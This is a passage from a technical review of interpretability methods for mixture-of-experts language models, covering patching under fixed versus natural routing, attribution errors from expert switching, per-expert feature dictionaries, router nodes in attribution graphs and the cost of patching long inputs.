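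Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and its router runs only the higher-scoring one, with a gate weight of 1. In the original run, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9. A adds 2 to the logit difference between two answers, while B would subtract 1. A researcher edits an earlier layer, and this lowers A's score to 0.8 but changes nothing else. B then runs instead of A, so the layer's contribution goes from +2 to −1 and the logit difference falls by 3.

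Attribution patching would estimate this effect as 0. A tiny change in A's score leaves its gate weight at 1, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is 0. Rerunning the edit while forcing the layer to keep A also gives 0, because A's own output hasn't changed. Both measures therefore miss the effect the edit has when the layer is free to switch experts.

Most real layers run several experts, which makes each jump smaller. In a standard softmax router, if expert $j$ replaces expert $i$, their scores are equal at the moment of the switch, and so are their gate weights. The layer's output therefore jumps by

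$$g\,\big(E_j(x) - E_i(x)\big),$$

where $g$ is the weight they share. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the eighth-ranked expert has an average weight of 0.074, so a swap worth −3 at full weight would be worth about −0.22. But one edit can cause switches in several layers.

### What fixed and natural routing measure

Patching with natural routing measures what the model would do if an activation were different. It is the right way to predict the effects of an intervention, such as disabling an expert or steering the model, because the routers will respond to that intervention when the model is in use.

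Patching with fixed routing measures only how an activation influenced the output through the experts that actually ran. This suits a researcher who wants to divide credit for one recorded output among the components that produced it. Researchers similarly freeze attention patterns when they build attribution graphs.

Either measure can mislead when it is used in place of the other. In the example, the edited component has an effect of 0 under fixed routing, but a researcher who removed it expecting no change would find that the output changed. Under natural routing it has an effect of 3, although it only kept B from running and its own output favoured neither answer. Fixed routing can also give an expert inputs that the router would never have sent to it, so the result may describe a state that the model never enters.

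Which routers the researcher holds fixed also matters. The researcher can keep the original experts in the edited layer, in all later layers, or in both, and can either freeze the gate weights or let them change in response to the edit. Two studies that report "fixed routing" may therefore have run different experiments.

### Restoring one expert's contribution to a fact

Patching the output of a whole MoE layer avoids some of these choices, but it doesn't show which experts were responsible. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tried to separate the experts' effects in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the logit difference between the true answer, Virginia, and a false one, Milan. They corrupted a run by adding random noise to the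 vectors of the subject's tokens, then restored the clean output of one MoE layer at the last token of the prompt. They used 128 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice.

For each expert $e$, they computed its contribution $c_e$ to the layer's output in both runs, and added the difference to the corrupted run:

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised})$$

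An expert contributes zero to any run in which the router did not select it. The researchers did not let the router choose a replacement or rescale the remaining gate weights, so routing stayed fixed in the layer they studied. They do not say whether they also fixed routing in later layers.

The researchers considered only experts that were active on at least half of the facts used for selection, and chose the one with the highest average recovery. The table gives the results on the test facts, in logits.

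| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 44 | 19 |
| Recovery from the layer's whole output | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Recovery from the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Selected expert minus other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 alone provided 51.4% of the layer's recovery. Lu and colleagues found that a high gate weight alone did not explain this, since the expert recovered 0.459 more than the active expert with the closest weight. Patch size did not fully explain it either, since an advantage of 0.188 remained after they scaled both patches to the same length. When they inserted the expert's patch from one fact into the run for another, recovery was −0.032, so the patch carries something specific to the fact. Most of the recovery came from raising the true answer (by 0.394), and a little came from lowering the false one (by 0.069).

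The choice of expert was also stable. The researchers repeated the selection with five random splits of the facts and five thresholds for how often an expert had to be active, and selected expert 69 all 25 times.

However, the 51.4% is a share of a small recovery. The noise lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average. Restoring layer 44 at the last token recovered about 16% of that loss, and restoring expert 69 recovered about 8%. The true answer never became the model's top prediction. Among the more common types of fact, average recovery ranged from 1.39 for where a person worked to 0.02 for genre, though each of these two averages covers fewer than ten facts.

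Expert 69 doesn't look like a narrow specialist either. The router selected it on 116 of the 128 test facts, which covered countries, languages, employers and other subjects, while an average expert in this model runs on one token in 16. Its patches did not work on other facts, so it seems to add different content for different facts. From a label such as "recalls facts", a reader might predict when the expert runs but could infer little about what it writes.

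In Mixtral, the selected expert recovered less than the other active expert. With looser filters and 256 test facts, the gap was −0.124 and its confidence interval included zero, so the safest reading is that the selected expert isn't special. Other experts may be special, since the selection rule excluded any that were active on fewer than half of the facts. Mixtral runs two of eight experts per token, so at most four could qualify.

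Lu and colleagues attribute Mixtral's recovery to the pair of experts that the router selected. That pair beat random pairs by 0.303, but the comparison is weak because some random pairs had nothing to restore. On 58 of the 128 facts, the clean and corrupted runs used the same two experts, so 15 of the 27 alternative pairs consist of experts that were inactive in both runs. On the other 70 facts, they compared the selected pair only with other pairs of experts that had run in at least one of the two runs, and its lead was 0.176. This is better evidence, although every alternative pair still includes an expert that was inactive in the clean run.

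The results apply only to the last token of the prompt, so we can't tell from them where the model stores a fact or how information about the subject reaches that token. Qwen3's smaller experts may have narrower roles than Mixtral's, as Lu and colleagues suggest, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish that. The models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data, and the researchers tested them on different sets of facts.

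*What MoE Routing Controls* found that removing a single expert from Qwen3-30B-A3B had no reliable effect. Expert 69's recovery is compatible with that finding, because an expert's contribution can help without being necessary.

### Why better gradients don't find the switch

In dense models, one can improve gradient estimates of patching effects by including curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* divides the change $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps, and adds a first- and second-order estimate for each:

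$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\,\nabla M(a_j)\cdot\delta + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_j)\,\delta \right], \qquad a_j = a + \frac{j}{K}\,\delta$$

This requires only the product of $H$ with one vector, which takes about one extra backward pass per step. On a name-tracking task in GPT-2, the error for the five most important attention heads fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with one step and to 3.0% with five. A single step can also overshoot. In Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

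The error bound shrinks with $K^2$, but only if the curvature changes gradually between $a$ and $a+\delta$. A switch of experts breaks this condition. In the example with A and B, the first and second derivatives are 0 on both sides of the switch, so the estimate is 0 for any number of steps. The paper's tests used only dense models, with at most 9 billion parameters, so they did not include a switch of experts. The paper also proposes a warning score, which compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate. This score may not reveal a pending switch, because the score too depends on derivatives at the starting point.

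Xu and colleagues state the problem in general form. Let $f(t)$ be the output when the researcher has made a fraction $t$ of the edit, and let $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ be the points where the experts switch. Then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big].$$

The integral covers the smooth changes and the sum covers the jumps. Taking more gradient samples improves the estimate of the integral but still leaves out the sum, even if the model recomputes its routing at every sample. In the example, the integral is 0 and the single jump is −3.

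The same gap appears when researchers attribute an output to tokens in the prompt. Integrated gradients moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to the real prompt, averages the gradient along the way, and gives each token a share of the change in output. For a smooth model, the shares add up to the total change. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, checked whether they did for OLMoE-1B-7B on 60 questions. When the routers selected experts again at each step, the median difference between the sum of the shares and the total change was 56% of the total change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When every step used the experts selected on the real prompt, it was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

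Fixing the experts therefore removed much, but not all, of the discrepancy. In pilots on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, fixing the experts also changed the discrepancy considerably, but it did not settle at a low value in either setting. Part of the remaining discrepancy may come from the path, which starts from an all-zero input that resembles no real text.

Attribution shares that don't add up to the correct total can still rank tokens usefully. Nguyen removed tokens from OLMoE's input in order of attribution, which beat a random order for 91% of the outputs tested. Adding tokens back in order of attribution beat a random order for 78%. The size of the discrepancy in the total was only weakly related to how well the ranking performed.

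### How much switching matters

Xu and colleagues directly measured the effect of switching experts. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 158 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. At the last token of each question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in one, two or three chosen layers. They then measured how much the logit difference between the correct answer and its strongest competitor changed.

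For 24 of the questions, they ran 32 combinations of two or three replacements under both kinds of routing. Under fixed routing, later layers kept their original experts but could adjust the gate weights. Under natural routing, at least one later layer switched experts after 91.5% of the edits in Qwen and 83.5% in Gemma. On average, an edit changed the selected experts in 3.2 later layers in Qwen and 2.3 in Gemma.

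The table compares the measured effects with a gradient estimate that uses five steps and includes curvature. Effects and errors are in logits.

| | Qwen, natural | Qwen, fixed | Gemma, natural | Gemma, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Average error of estimate | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Share of the five largest effects found | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

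Fixing the routing reduced the error by a factor of more than 200 in Qwen and nearly 90 in Gemma, so ordinary curvature is not the main source of the error. Increasing the number of steps from five to twenty under natural routing barely reduced the error in Qwen, from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on a smaller set of edits.

The 91.2% ratio cited earlier for Qwen compares these average sizes. Switching strengthens some effects and weakens or reverses others, and much of this cancels out in the averages, so the ratio doesn't mean that switching accounts for only 9% of the effect. For a given edit in Qwen, the two effects differed by 0.0583 on average, more than half the size of a typical effect. In Gemma, they differed by 0.1233, about 31% of a typical effect.

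The fixed-routing result supports the view that methods developed on dense models carry over to mixture-of-experts models, since one such method was almost exact once the experts stayed the same. Gradients are still useful under natural routing. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro questions, plain attribution patching had an average error of 0.0676, compared with 0.1223 for predicting no change.

For the redefinition view, it matters whether the same edits rank highest under both kinds of routing. Xu and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their data allow a rough answer. A one-step estimate uses only the starting point, where no later expert has switched, so it is the same under both kinds of routing and should be close to the fixed-routing effect. Its top five included 65.8% of the true natural-routing top five in Qwen and 71.7% in Gemma, compared with 15.6% for guessing. Changing the routing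 rule would therefore probably replace one or two of the five most influential edits.

These figures might understate the problem. The edited layers were 27, 31 and 35 of Qwen's 40, and 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma's 30, so there were few later routers to affect. The edits also affected only the last token. Edits to an early layer or to many positions could cause more switches.

### Predicting the switches

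Xu and colleagues also developed a correction that estimates the effect of expert switches without running the edit. From one ordinary run, they record each router's scores and the outputs of its candidate experts, including those the router did not select. They use derivatives to approximate how each expert's output would change the scores of later routers and the final logit difference. For a given edit, they go through the layers in order, predict each router's new scores, apply the model's selection rule, and carry the estimated effects of any switch forward to later routers and the logit difference.

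At router $s$, let $z_s$ be the original scores, $d_s$ their predicted change, $g_s$ the function that turns scores into gate weights and $L_s$ its derivative. The change in gate weights that a gradient would miss is

$$r_s = g_s(z_s + d_s) - g_s(z_s) - L_s d_s,$$

and the predicted response is $S = \sum_s R_s r_s$, where $R_s$ holds the effect of each expert's output on the logit difference. They calculate $S$ twice, once letting later layers choose new experts and once holding the original ones, and add the difference to the one-step gradient estimate:

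$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{gradient}} + S_{\text{natural}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

In the example with A and B, the gate weights go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and the derivative $L$ is 0, so $r = (-1, 1)$. With $R = (2, -1)$, the natural response is $-2 - 1 = -3$. The fixed response and the gradient estimate are both 0, so the prediction is $-3$, which is correct. In a real model the prediction is only approximate, because the method uses the experts' outputs from the original run, which the edit would change.

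Across all 158 questions, the correction reduced the error of the five-step estimate by 60–63% on each of the three benchmarks in Qwen and by 22–47% in Gemma. On the 32 combinations, it found 79.2% of the five largest effects in Qwen, up from 63.3%. In Gemma, the share rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, an increase about as large as its standard error.

The gains depend on numerical precision. Xu and colleagues ran the main experiments with 32-bit numbers, but people usually run such models at 16 bits or fewer. In earlier 16-bit tests on 56 questions, the correction reduced the error by only 6% in Qwen and 14% in Gemma. Rounding can change the scores enough to interfere with the estimates, a problem the researchers leave open.

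The correction is also slower than the experiment it would replace. In Qwen, preparing each prompt took 67.3 seconds and calculating the derivatives for 32 edits took another 44.3 seconds, while running those edits took 2.33 seconds. Reusing a prepared prompt for thousands of edits wouldn't make the correction faster than running them, since the derivatives alone took 19 times as long as the edits in Qwen and five times as long in Gemma. For now, researchers who want natural-routing effects at the last token are better off running the edits. The correction is more useful as evidence about the cause of the gradients' error, because a simplified model of expert switching accounts for much of that error.

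### When changing the routing changes the answer

An edit that switches experts may have a large effect without revealing what the routers represent. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) examined this problem in nine MoE models, including OLMoE, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and two sizes of gpt-oss. They used 290 pairs of mathematical solutions. The solutions in each pair were identical up to a step that was correct in one and wrong in the other. Each model judged whether that step was correct, and they measured its margin $M$, the log probability of answering "incorrect" minus that of answering "correct", each averaged over the tokens in its answer.

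In eight models, a simple classifier could use the routers' scores to distinguish correct from incorrect steps, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then copied router scores from one solution's run into the other's, left the text unchanged and let each layer select experts using the copied scores.

Copying the router scores in one layer, for every token of the step, changed only 0.5% to 2.6% of the verdicts. Copying them in every MoE layer changed 6% to 23%, compared with 3% to 11% for random changes of the same size. Overwriting every layer's scores makes one solution run on the experts chosen for another, and the routers can't respond to the edit within the step. This differs from both natural routing and fixed routing in the earlier sense.

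One might conclude that the routers told the model whether the step was correct. But suppose that the margin is +1 for the incorrect step and −1 for the correct one, and that an edit disrupts the model so much that both margins become 0. Each margin has moved towards the other's verdict, although the edit carried no information about correctness. Du and colleagues therefore kept the receiving run $r$ the same and compared two sources from another problem, one with an incorrect step ($E$) and one with a correct step ($C$):

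$$D = M(r \leftarrow E) - M(r \leftarrow C)$$

$D$ would be positive if the copied scores conveyed correctness. When the researchers copied scores in a single layer, at the last token of the step, $D$ was indistinguishable from zero in all nine models. When they copied scores in every layer across the whole step, $D$ was clearly positive only in gpt-oss-20b. The larger gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly overall to the copied routing, but its $D$ was close to zero.

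The test can detect such information where it exists. Copying the residual stream after a single layer, again at the last token, gave a clearly positive $D$ in eight of the nine models, though in OLMoE much of this seemed to reflect the wording of the steps. The stronger effect is unsurprising because the residual stream carries far more information than the router's scores. The routing results do not prove that routing conveys nothing about correctness, but they limit how much it could convey. In six models, the upper end of the confidence interval for $D$ was below 15% of the overall effect of copying the routing in every layer.

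## Feature dictionaries and circuit graphs for mixture-of-experts layers

Patching can show that an expert affects an answer, but not which features the expert reads or writes. In dense models, researchers find features with sparse autoencoders and transcoders and link the latents in an attribution graph. A dense feed-forward layer has one input and one output, so there are few places to attach a dictionary. An MoE layer also has a router, a separate output for each expert and a weighted sum of those outputs. A dictionary attached at any one of these points captures only part of the layer's computation.

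### Where to attach a dictionary

| Placement | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream | Features available to the router and the experts | Which layer or expert wrote a feature |
| SAE on the summed MoE output | Features that the layer as a whole adds | Contributions that cancel out between experts |
| SAE on each expert's output | Features that each expert writes | Features that are strong only after the outputs are added |
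| Transcoder for the whole layer | Which input features lead to which output features | The router's choice and the division of work among experts |

Lasy and colleagues used the residual stream because it is the router's input. Zhuo and colleagues used the experts' summed output. They could still divide each latent's activation exactly among the experts, but they could not recover contributions that cancelled out in the sum. If one expert writes +2 along some direction and another writes −2, the sum contains nothing in that direction, so learning a latent for it would not reduce the training loss of an SAE trained on the sum.

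A separate dictionary for each expert would pick up both of those writes but can miss a feature that many experts each write weakly. Suppose eight experts each add 0.25 along a direction, for a total of 2. The direction may be a minor part of each expert's output, so a dictionary that allows only a few active latents per expert would probably omit it, even if it is one of the strongest features in the sum.

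A transcoder for the whole layer has to model the router as well as the experts. Each of its latents activates when the input's projection onto one direction exceeds a threshold. A neuron inside an expert runs only if the router scores that expert above most of the others, and a single threshold can only approximate this condition.

The number of experts also determines how much training data each dictionary gets. If the router selects $k$ of $N$ experts, a corpus of $T$ tokens gives each expert $Tk/N$ examples on average. Ten million tokens would give each expert 1.25 million examples in gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts, and 625,000 in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which selects 8 of 128. Giving every Gemma expert ten million examples would take at least 160 million tokens, and more if the router selects some experts rarely. Any feature that many experts share also has to be learned separately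 in each of their dictionaries. But each dictionary has a narrower range of outputs to describe.

### One small dictionary per expert

Bistras and Johnson tested whether this trade is worthwhile in the 15th of Gemma 4 26B-A4B's 30 layers. They gave each of the 128 routed experts its own set of 512 latents. An expert's latents are available only when the router selects that expert, and at most four of them describe its output. A token therefore has access to 4,096 of the 65,536 latents and uses up to 32.

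They trained the banks on ten million tokens of web text and scored them by the share of variance explained:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum \|g\,(y-\hat{y})\|^2}{\sum \|g\,(y-\bar{y})\|^2}$$

Here $y$ is the output of a selected expert, $g$ is its gate weight, $\hat{y}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{y}$ is the average output in the training data. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting $\bar{y}$ scores 0.

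The researchers compared the expert banks with three controls. Two assign banks by rank, meaning the expert's place in the router's ordering for that token, from first to eighth. The third keeps 128 banks but shuffles which expert uses which bank for each new text sequence. The transcoder versions predict each selected expert's output from the layer's input.

| Arrangement | Banks × latents | Latents available per token | SAE | Transcoder |
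|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank per expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One wide bank per rank | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One narrow bank per rank | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled expert banks | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Random variation between runs doesn't explain the lead. The researchers trained each arrangement three times, and the worst run with expert banks beat the best run of every control. The SAE's lead over the wide rank banks grew from about 0.028 after two million training tokens to about 0.038 after ten million.

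Some of the lead probably comes from each expert being able to write to at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions. A bank for one expert only has to cover that expert's space, while a rank bank has to cover the outputs of all 128 experts. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how much this contributes. The limit would help single-expert banks even if the experts had random weights and no recognisable roles, so the lead isn't evidence that experts have such roles.

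The controls also have weaknesses. The wide rank banks store as many latents as the expert banks, but the same expert can appear at any rank, so they may need up to eight copies of each latent for that expert. If a wide bank divided its latents evenly, it would have 64 for each expert, compared with 512 in an expert bank. A single pool of 65,536 latents, applied to each expert's output separately, would be a fairer comparison. In the transcoder test, the shuffled banks had little chance of doing well because all eight open banks receive the same input, which doesn't identify the expert each bank has to predict.

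The wide rank banks did worse at prediction than the narrow ones, despite having 16 times as many latents. They may have needed more than the 611 training updates that every arrangement received. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge this and say their result is about learning quickly from little data.

They also say that they didn't label the latents, test the effect of changing them, or measure how much the model's predictions suffer when it runs on the reconstructions. They scored each expert's output separately, so it is unknown whether the errors cancel or build up when the model adds the outputs together. They didn't check whether different banks learned the same latent. They had consulted the evaluation text while developing the method, and already knew the expert banks' results when they trained the controls. The expert banks took 10–16% longer to train than the wide rank banks.

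Even the best SAE leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. An attribution graph built on these banks would therefore need large error nodes.

### Neurons instead of trained dictionaries

Each of these banks has 512 latents for an expert with 704 neurons, so the dictionary is smaller than the set of neurons it describes. Bistras and Johnson suggest comparing the dictionary with a much simpler method that keeps the expert's four strongest neurons, but they haven't run that comparison.

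There is some reason to expect neurons to do well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders for dense models and found that many latents are near-copies of single neurons. Each neuron in these models has two input directions, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. When it is strongly active, it responds mainly to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if its output is positive and to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if its output is negative. The researchers therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each output sign, and counted a latent as a copy if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one such unit.

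About two-thirds of the way through the models, copies of neurons made up 38% to 83% of all latent activations. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In most pairs, more than half of the latents that appeared in both transcoders were copies. The other latents mostly depended on the starting weights, so it is doubtful that they correspond to anything specific in the model.

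MoE layers have so many neurons that a transcoder may have little to add. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 512 neurons. Counting positive and negative activations separately, that makes 263,168 units per layer. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, a typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 latents. At best, such a transcoder might just reproduce the neurons.

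In practice, when they trained a whole-layer transcoder on one layer of the model, only 25.6% of the neurons had a copy among its latents. Starting the latents at the neurons' own directions raised the share to 44.0%. They advise against transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron, which they say rules out transcoders for MoE models.

That advice seems too strong. The SAEs that Zhuo and colleagues trained had about 11 latents for each expert neuron in the layer, so dictionaries of the required width are feasible. Shabalin and Piotrowski also didn't test whether the latents that aren't copies are useful in an MoE model. In dense models, transcoders captured some features that single neurons did not.

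Their clearest example uses 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the unit in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the passage that activated that unit most strongly contained the pair. In the dense Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder latents and none of the chosen neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, it did for 20.1% of the chosen neurons in routed experts and 0.9% of another group that the paper labels only "neurons", probably those of the shared expert.

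They treat the 20.1% as preliminary evidence that larger MoE models could have neurons as specific as transcoder latents. But a layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 90,112 routed neurons, compared with 2,112 in the shared expert and 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. As in the probing study by Herbst and colleagues, having more neurons to choose from could by itself raise the score. The measure is also sensitive to training choices. Two transcoders for Qwen3 4B detected the pairs almost equally well, but one scored 2.6% and the other 21.7%.

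### Adding the router to an attribution graph

An attribution graph needs a rule for handling the router, whether its nodes are latents or neurons. Existing graphs do not represent the router. In Yang and colleagues' graphs, for example, every node is an input token, an active latent or an output logit.

The simplest rule is to freeze the router, as these graphs already do with attention. The researcher records which experts ran and treats their gate weights as constants. If unit $u$ belongs to expert $i$, its influence on a later unit $t$ is

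$$A_{u \to t} = a_u\, g_i\, f_{\text{dec}}^{(u)\top} J\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)},$$

which is the earlier formula for edges with the gate weight $g_i$ added. Such a graph shows what the selected experts did, but not why the router selected them. It therefore has the same blind spot as patching under fixed routing.

To explain the selection, the graph would need nodes for the router's scores. Their incoming edges are fairly easy to compute, because the score $s_i = r_i \cdot x$ is linear in the residual stream $x$ once the researcher freezes the normalisation. Unit $u$ contributes $a_u f_{\text{dec}}^{(u)\top} J\, r_i$ to this score, where the router's vector $r_i$ replaces a latent's input direction.

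Something similar already exists for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs on the website Neuronpedia that show why an attention unit in the dense model Qwen3-1.7B attends from one position to another. An attention score depends on both a query and a key, so the graphs list pairs of features as well as single features. A router score should be simpler to explain because $r_i$ is fixed and only $x$ changes.

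The score alone doesn't determine whether the expert runs, however. What matters is the margin that Lasy and colleagues used to explain routing. If $i$ is the lowest-scoring expert to be selected and $j$ is the highest-scoring one left out, it is

$$s_i - s_j = (r_i - r_j) \cdot x.$$

Suppose a latent for computer code adds 3.0 to the score of $i$ and 2.9 to the score of $j$. Its edge to the score of $i$ would look important, although the latent adds only 0.1 to the margin of $i$ over $j$. The graph should therefore have nodes for margins.

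The edges into these nodes would also have to reach back many layers, since a graph that linked each router only to the one before it would probably miss relevant influences. *Beyond the Previous Layer* (Li, Tahara and Sei, 2026) tested how well earlier expert selections predict a router's scores. In OLMoE, selections in the preceding layer explained 59.9% of the variance in the scores, and those in the preceding eleven layers explained 66.5%. In JetMoE, another MoE model, using four layers instead of one added 14 points at one depth and 21 at another. A nonlinear predictor that used only the most recent selection gained less than one point over a linear one, so the extra information came from earlier layers. These are correlations, though, and earlier selections may predict later scores only because both depend on the same token.

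Outgoing edges are harder because a score affects the output in two ways. While the same experts stay selected, a higher score increases an expert's gate weight at the others' expense. If the router applies a softmax to the selected scores, the layer's output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i} = g_i\,\big(E_i(x) - y\big),$$

so a higher score pulls the layer's output towards that of expert $i$. Researchers can calculate this edge from the original run. But if expert $j$ replaces expert $i$, the edge also has to include the jump that gradients miss. To find its size, researchers have to run expert $j$, which the model itself did not run. The graph would then mix what happened with what would have happened, and the edges into a unit would no longer add up to its actual input.

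The layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight, so credit also has to be divided between the router and the expert. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in neurons that multiply two numbers together. When tracing influence through these neurons, it halves the gradient at each multiplication to avoid counting the same effect twice. Applied to gate weights, this rule would assign half of an expert's contribution to the features that raised its score, whereas freezing the gate weights assigns all of it to the expert.

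### Early graphs of MoE models

Shabalin and Piotrowski built neuron graphs for three MoE models, though they call the work preliminary. They inspected a few graphs for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which runs 10 of 512 experts, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In many layers, one routed expert seemed to dominate, and the neurons it contributed had similar themes.

They then measured this concentration in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, using 23 short prompts covering code, facts, arithmetic, sequences and languages other than English. For each layer, they added up the influence of each expert's neurons and calculated the Gini index of these totals, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when one expert has nearly all of it. The index averaged 0.92, whereas it would have averaged 0.62 if each node's influence had been split evenly among the eight experts active on its token. In layers with at least 20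 routed neurons in every graph, the figures were 0.88 and 0.55. On average, the top two experts held more than half of the routed influence.

This partly matches the readability view, which predicts that a few experts with fitting descriptions account for most of an effect. The evidence that the descriptions fit is much weaker than the evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few experts, because it rests on the researchers' impressions of a few graphs. Pruning may also exaggerate the concentration, since it removes weak neurons and can eliminate an expert's contribution.

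The shared expert is a larger problem for this view. In most layers it had more influence than all the routed experts combined, and in the last five layers no routed neurons survived pruning. In the Qwen graphs, the researchers found the shared expert's neurons largely polysemantic. A graph of Gemma 4 26B-A4B may therefore depend mostly on a component that works like a dense layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect either that routed experts matter less in some layers or that the graphs measure their influence badly. One possible cause is the halving rule, which, if it also applies at the gate weights, would halve the routed experts' influence but not the shared expert's, because the router doesn't weight the shared expert's output.

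### How important neurons change during training

These graphs and dictionaries describe finished models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, instead compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B at checkpoints throughout training. They used 906 examples of 12 kinds of relation, such as countries and their capitals. To score a neuron, they measured how much its output $o_v$ raises the log probability of the correct word $w$ when added to the residual stream:

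$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + o_v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

For a neuron inside an expert, $o_v$ includes the gate weight.

At each checkpoint, they took the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores and compared them with the top 1% at the next checkpoint. The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps, the overlap averaged 25.3% in OLMoE and 6.1% in OLMo. By the end of OLMoE's training, at 1.2 million steps, it had reached 44.2%.

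Routing explains part of this difference, because a neuron can score only when its expert runs. If the same eighth of OLMoE's neurons ran at every checkpoint, two random choices of the top 1% would overlap by about 4%, compared with 0.5% if all neurons could run. Even 4% is far below 25%, so OLMoE's important neurons do seem more stable.

The researchers also measured the share of all increases in importance that went to the 1% of neurons that gained most at each checkpoint. It was 48.9% in OLMoE and 26.4% in OLMo. They claim that almost half of the increases keep going to the same 1% of neurons, but their measure doesn't show this, because the top 1% could be different neurons at each checkpoint.

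Finally, they disabled the components with the highest scores and measured how often the correct word remained among the model's ten most likely predictions.

| Disabled | Drop in OLMoE | Drop in OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

They conclude that OLMoE spreads its knowledge more widely. The result for neurons is hard to interpret, because on a given prompt some of the disabled neurons may belong to experts that wouldn't have run anyway. The result for attention heads doesn't have this problem, since both models run every head on every token. Ten heads are also a larger share of OLMoE's 256 than of OLMo's 1,024, so the small drop in OLMoE is striking.

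It is less clear that the MoE design caused it, because OLMo has twice as many layers and uses far more parameters per token, while OLMoE trained on twice as much text, with more code and mathematics. Whatever the cause, the head results suggest that the components that contribute most to an answer in a graph of OLMoE may not be necessary for it.

### Published tools

Software for MoE circuit tracing exists but is limited. In May 2026, the open-source library circuit-tracer, documented in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, listed transcoders for models from five families. The only MoE model was gpt-oss-20b, which had a cross-layer transcoder, and the others were dense Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The updates that Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 added support for another type of transcoder, but nothing specific to routers or experts.

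A standard cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b can produce graphs of features, but it imitates the output of whole layers, so those graphs have no nodes for experts or router scores. If the "131k" in its name is the number of latents per layer, it has about 1.4 latents for each of the layer's 92,160 expert neurons, well below the four that Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend. Bistras and Johnson have released their code and settings for dictionaries that keep experts separate, but researchers would still have to train these dictionaries for other layers and models.

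## The cost of patching and circuit tracing over long inputs

Most published circuits explain a model's response to a sentence or two, while many current models accept 100,000 tokens or more. On the view that existing methods carry over to long inputs, the main difference is how much computation they need. This is easy to estimate for a model with 48 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,536 heads in all.

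| | 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed to patch every head at every position | 153,600 | 153.6 million |
| Entries in one head's full attention pattern | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| Memory for that pattern, at two bytes per entry | 20 KB | 20 GB |
| Memory for the patterns of all 1,536 heads | 31 MB | 31 TB |

Each run also takes longer, because the work grows at least in proportion to length. Going from 100 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the compute for one run by at least 1,000 and for the whole sweep by at least a million. If one long run took ten seconds, the sweep would take 49 years on a single machine. A patch can't affect earlier layers or earlier positions, so researchers can reuse stored results for those, but this reduces the work by only a factor of three or four.

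Patching smaller components makes the sweep even longer. *AtP* cites Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, which has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of only 1,024 tokens. Researchers usually want an average over many prompts, which multiplies the computation again.

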